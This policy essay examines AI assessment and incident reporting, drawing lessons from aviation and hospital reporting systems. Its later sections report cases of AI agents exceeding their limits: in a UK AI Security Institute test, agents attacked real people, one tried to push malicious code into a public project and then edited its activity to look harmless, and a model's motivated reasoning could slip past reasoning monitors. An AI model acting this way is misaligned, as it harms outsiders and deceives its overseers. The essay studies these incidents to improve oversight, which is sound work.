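Badly designed assessment can be worse than useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that it could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The nonprofit cites the audit required by New York's hiring law as an example of one too narrow to change much. An assessment would protect companies more than the public if, for instance, an auditor ran only a few easy tests and the resulting certificate shielded the developer from lawsuits.

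The proposals it discusses range from audits of particular uses of AI to government approval before release. Some would create private bodies to certify models. If developers could choose between competing certifiers, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that Gujarati factories hired.

Payment is less of a problem in the current embedded arrangements than it was in Gujarat. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. METR has other funding, including commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. But the companies control access, which evaluators need just as much as money. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to give them more access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the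 company will not invite it back.

Gujarat's reforms suggest a remedy. A regulator could maintain a list of qualified auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. New York already plans to charge large developers for its AI office's running costs, so the levy would have some precedent. Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified auditors and some would have conflicts of interest. But a regulator could still choose the auditor and guarantee its access for several years, which would make it harder for a developer to punish an unwelcome finding.

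Giving auditors deep access creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets would be a more attractive target. The embedded assessors reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, but this gives the company more control over what they can take away.

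Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators also need the right skills and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people with full access could still miss a biological danger if none of them knew biology.

Audits differ so much that readers learn little from knowing only that a company was audited. Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would show these differences, because they reflect how much an auditor had to take on trust. METR's June test of Mythos 5 and its eleven weeks inside Anthropic were both independent assessments, but the eleven weeks support much stronger conclusions about the company. Published levels would also let a legislature require a particular depth of examination, so that a developer could not satisfy the law with the shallowest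 audit available.

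## Does incident reporting reduce later harm?

Incident reports have led people to fix particular hazards, but there is little evidence that reporting lowers the overall rate of harm, even in aviation and medicine, which have used it for decades. AI reporting laws are too new to have shown results. The best-documented AI case is a UK government test that went wrong in July 2026. The organisations involved changed their practices within weeks. However, OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident four days before the problems with the test began, and that disclosure did not prevent them.

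### From near miss to changed practice

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no system for passing on such warnings, as NASA (2021) explains in a presentation on the reporting system that followed.

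A report prevents harm only if someone notices an event and reports it, an analyst works out why it happened, the warning reaches other people who face the same danger, and they change something. In 1974, one such warning did not reach the crew who needed it.

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, describes two premises behind incident reporting: a major accident usually follows many near misses with the same causes, and witnesses can describe details they might soon forget. The first premise is weaker for AI. A new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so its first serious incident may come without milder ones before it.

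Near misses can also show what prevented an accident. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failing during take-off. Airlines that study crews who reacted in time might be able to train others to do the same.

### What aviation reporting has achieved

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that can punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. They then remove all identifying details and destroy the original.

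A pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting the violation within ten days, provided it was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must also have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. It can still record the new violation.

NASA's aviation incident reporting system has helped to fix specific problems, although NASA cannot order anyone to act on its safety alerts. In 2023, after a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA promised to correct two charts that gave conflicting information about a holding pattern, the route aircraft fly while they wait. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one alert for about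 every 278 reports.

None of these figures measures how many accidents the system has prevented. The system opened to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and flying has also become safer because of better engines, collision warnings and training. The examples make it very plausible that reporting helped, but nobody can tell how much from the fall in accidents.

*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots. Confidential reporting helped airlines learn, but they still lacked opportunities to learn, especially from incidents caused by poor decisions. This may be because airlines can correct a chart more easily than a pilot's judgement.

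### What hospital reporting has achieved

Some English hospitals report much more than others, which allows a comparison that American aviation doesn't. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 5.9 million reports that 148 hospital trusts sent to a national system between 2003 and 2013. About 70% of the incidents caused no harm, and 0.9% caused severe harm or death.

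Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have lower death rates. In 2011 the correlation between a hospital trust's reporting rate and its mortality, adjusted for differences between patients, was −0.01. Reporting rates had no significant link with patient satisfaction either. According to the paper's summary, hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but in the detailed results that correlation was only −0.15 and could easily be due to chance.

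A zero correlation does not prove that reporting is useless. Some hospitals may report more because their staff are careful, and others because more goes wrong, so the two effects could cancel out. The national system also sent safety warnings to every hospital, so hospitals that reported little could still benefit from others' reports.

Some systematic reviews, which bring together the research on a question, have concentrated on the reporting itself rather than its effects on patients. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviews research published between 1980 and 2014 on what makes staff more or less likely to report incidents. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) describes under-reporting, lack of feedback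 and insufficient learning as persistent problems. The lack of a proven benefit may therefore be due more to how hospitals run these systems than to the idea of incident reporting.

Preventable harm remains common in hospitals. *The SAFE Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found it in 7% of stays. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* notes that falls, medication errors and pressure ulcers recur year after year in many countries. Hospitals already know about these dangers, so another report of a fall may teach them little. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about reporting systems in general, and adds that the money spent on these systems might otherwise pay for safety improvements.

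### Why more reports can mean less harm

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 10% of them. Managers then make reporting confidential and fix some of the faults that staff describe. Incidents fall to 600, but staff now report half of them:

Before: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 reports

After: 600 × 0.50 = 300 reports

Incidents at the hospital have fallen by 40% while reports have tripled. A regulator who judged it by the number of reports would penalise it for improving, and staff might stop reporting.

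Real counts change for similar reasons. English acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, but 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, largely because more staff had begun to use the system. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety. Reports to the American aviation system fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but this does not show that each flight became safer, because the pandemic stopped much of the world's air travel in 2020.

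To estimate a rate of harm, a researcher also needs to know how many opportunities for harm there were and what share of incidents people reported. Reporting systems rarely provide either number. NASA (2017) describes its system as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses, which is a more realistic aim than estimating rates.

### What public databases and regulators know about AI incidents

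Like the AI Incident Database, other public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker therefore has the same gaps as the database, and a trend that appears in both comes from only one source.

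These collections are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm. But a rising count could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. The collections also miss incidents that no outsider has seen. During a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover this until August. The company published the finding in September, so for eight months a database built on news stories could not have included it.

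Reports to regulators should fill some of this gap, but neither California nor the European Commission appears to have said publicly how many it has received, if any. California's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

Even an official count of incidents would be hard to interpret. It could be low because of California's narrow definition of an incident, which left out OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. It could also rise even if reporting were working, because Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as AI improves.

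### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven AI models. Each agent had to complete a task on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

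In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

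| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its own security incident |
| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's test act against real people and organisations |
| 28 July | AISI detects unusual traffic and stops the test within about an hour |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents from other tests |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its incident report |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes changes to its practices |
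| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident from other tests |
| 1 October | AISI announces that most of its testing can resume |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

AISI discovered the problem partly by luck, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nothing was monitoring the agents' actions in real time, so the behaviour had continued for up to three days. AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left and notify the affected users. AISI told the public a week after the discovery.

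The report openly described AISI's own mistakes. Staff had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and faulty instructions in some runs had led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because other agents went out of bounds even with correct ones. Such details help other testers more than an announcement that something went wrong.

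#### What later investigation added

In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. In AISI's later simulated replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not reduce the attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials when it was given an explicit instruction not to attack and 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider.

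The model's written reasoning often contained poor arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and also found invalid justifications in other models' answers.

This finding matters for detecting later incidents because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning won't send an alert if it classifies a bad justification as acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident at the company for this reason.

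Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described the last two problems in its system cards but, as with falls in hospitals, the people who received the warnings had not done enough to prevent the harm.

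#### Did the reports change anything?

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour. These changes make a repeat of the same failure less likely.

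OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July did not prevent agents in AISI's test from starting to misbehave four days later. The agents had open internet access, and nobody was monitoring them live. Four days is very little time to redesign a test, but it may be enough to pause one. An urgent warning might therefore need to go directly to everyone who runs similar tests and recommend that they pause until they have checked their own set-up.

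AISI could measure whether its changes are working. In July, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If that rate continued and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no such attempt in 50 new runs would be

(112 / 122)^50 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

Fifty clean runs would therefore be meaningful evidence, but weaker than the formula suggests, because some of the July agents used what earlier agents had left behind. AISI would need to repeat the test with the same models and similar tasks. It would also need to count blocked attempts, to tell whether the models were behaving better or a better barrier was stopping them.

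The incident may also have made Anthropic less willing to give AISI access to its models. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). It is unclear whether the incident influenced that decision. AISI's riskiest hacking tests were still on hold, which could be an innocent explanation. But if testers come to believe that they will lose access to models by disclosing a mistake, they will have a reason not to report it.

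### Why people stay silent, and what might help

#### Liability

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who want to sue or fine it. The Record noted that the summer's disclosures raised questions about liability. Hospital staff respond to a similar risk. Howell and colleagues found that hospital trusts whose staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents tended to report less, while those that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed tended to report more. These links were weak, and the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for about 7% of the variation in reporting between trusts (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

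Regulators could offer AI companies a waiver on terms similar to those for pilots. A company could avoid a fine if it promptly reported a gap in a sandbox that it had previously missed, but not if it had knowingly skipped a required test. The waiver would not stop people who were harmed from suing, so lawmakers would have to decide separately whether a report could be used in court.

The anonymity NASA gives pilots who report incidents would be harder to provide in AI. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed description of an incident may reveal which company it came from. A neutral body could publish the technical lesson immediately and withhold identifying details until it could combine them with other companies' reports.

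Employees who report incidents need protection, as companies do. Some airlines have agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union that give pilots limited immunity when they report mistakes to their employer, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. In a related step, Anthropic has agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, whereas a permanent rule would also cover incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

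A lenient reporting system is unsuitable for deliberate wrongdoing. NASA stresses that its system is not for whistleblowing or enforcement, so employees who suspect a cover-up need a separate way to report to a regulator.

#### Reputation

Companies that search hardest for incidents can look the most dangerous, because a company that never looks can report zero. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

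Companies should therefore publish how many incidents they found, how many records they searched and how they searched them. Anthropic's fourth incident also suggests that an outside investigation can improve reporting even before it reaches a conclusion. Using Claude to check Claude's behaviour makes it practical to review millions of transcripts, but it may miss cases where the reviewing model accepts the same faulty justifications. People could check a random sample of the transcripts it clears.

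#### Unclear definitions

AISI's July incident could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 unsanctioned actions. If one company reports each action and another reports only the overall incident, their totals won't be comparable. A regulator could avoid this by publishing worked examples of what to report and how to count it.

A reporting rule should also say who has to report. The EU and California require developers to report, but AISI is a government body that tests other organisations' models. It disclosed its incident without being required to, but a private testing company that could lose contracts by doing so might not. Extending the duty to outside testers would cover incidents that a developer may never see because they happen on someone else's computers.
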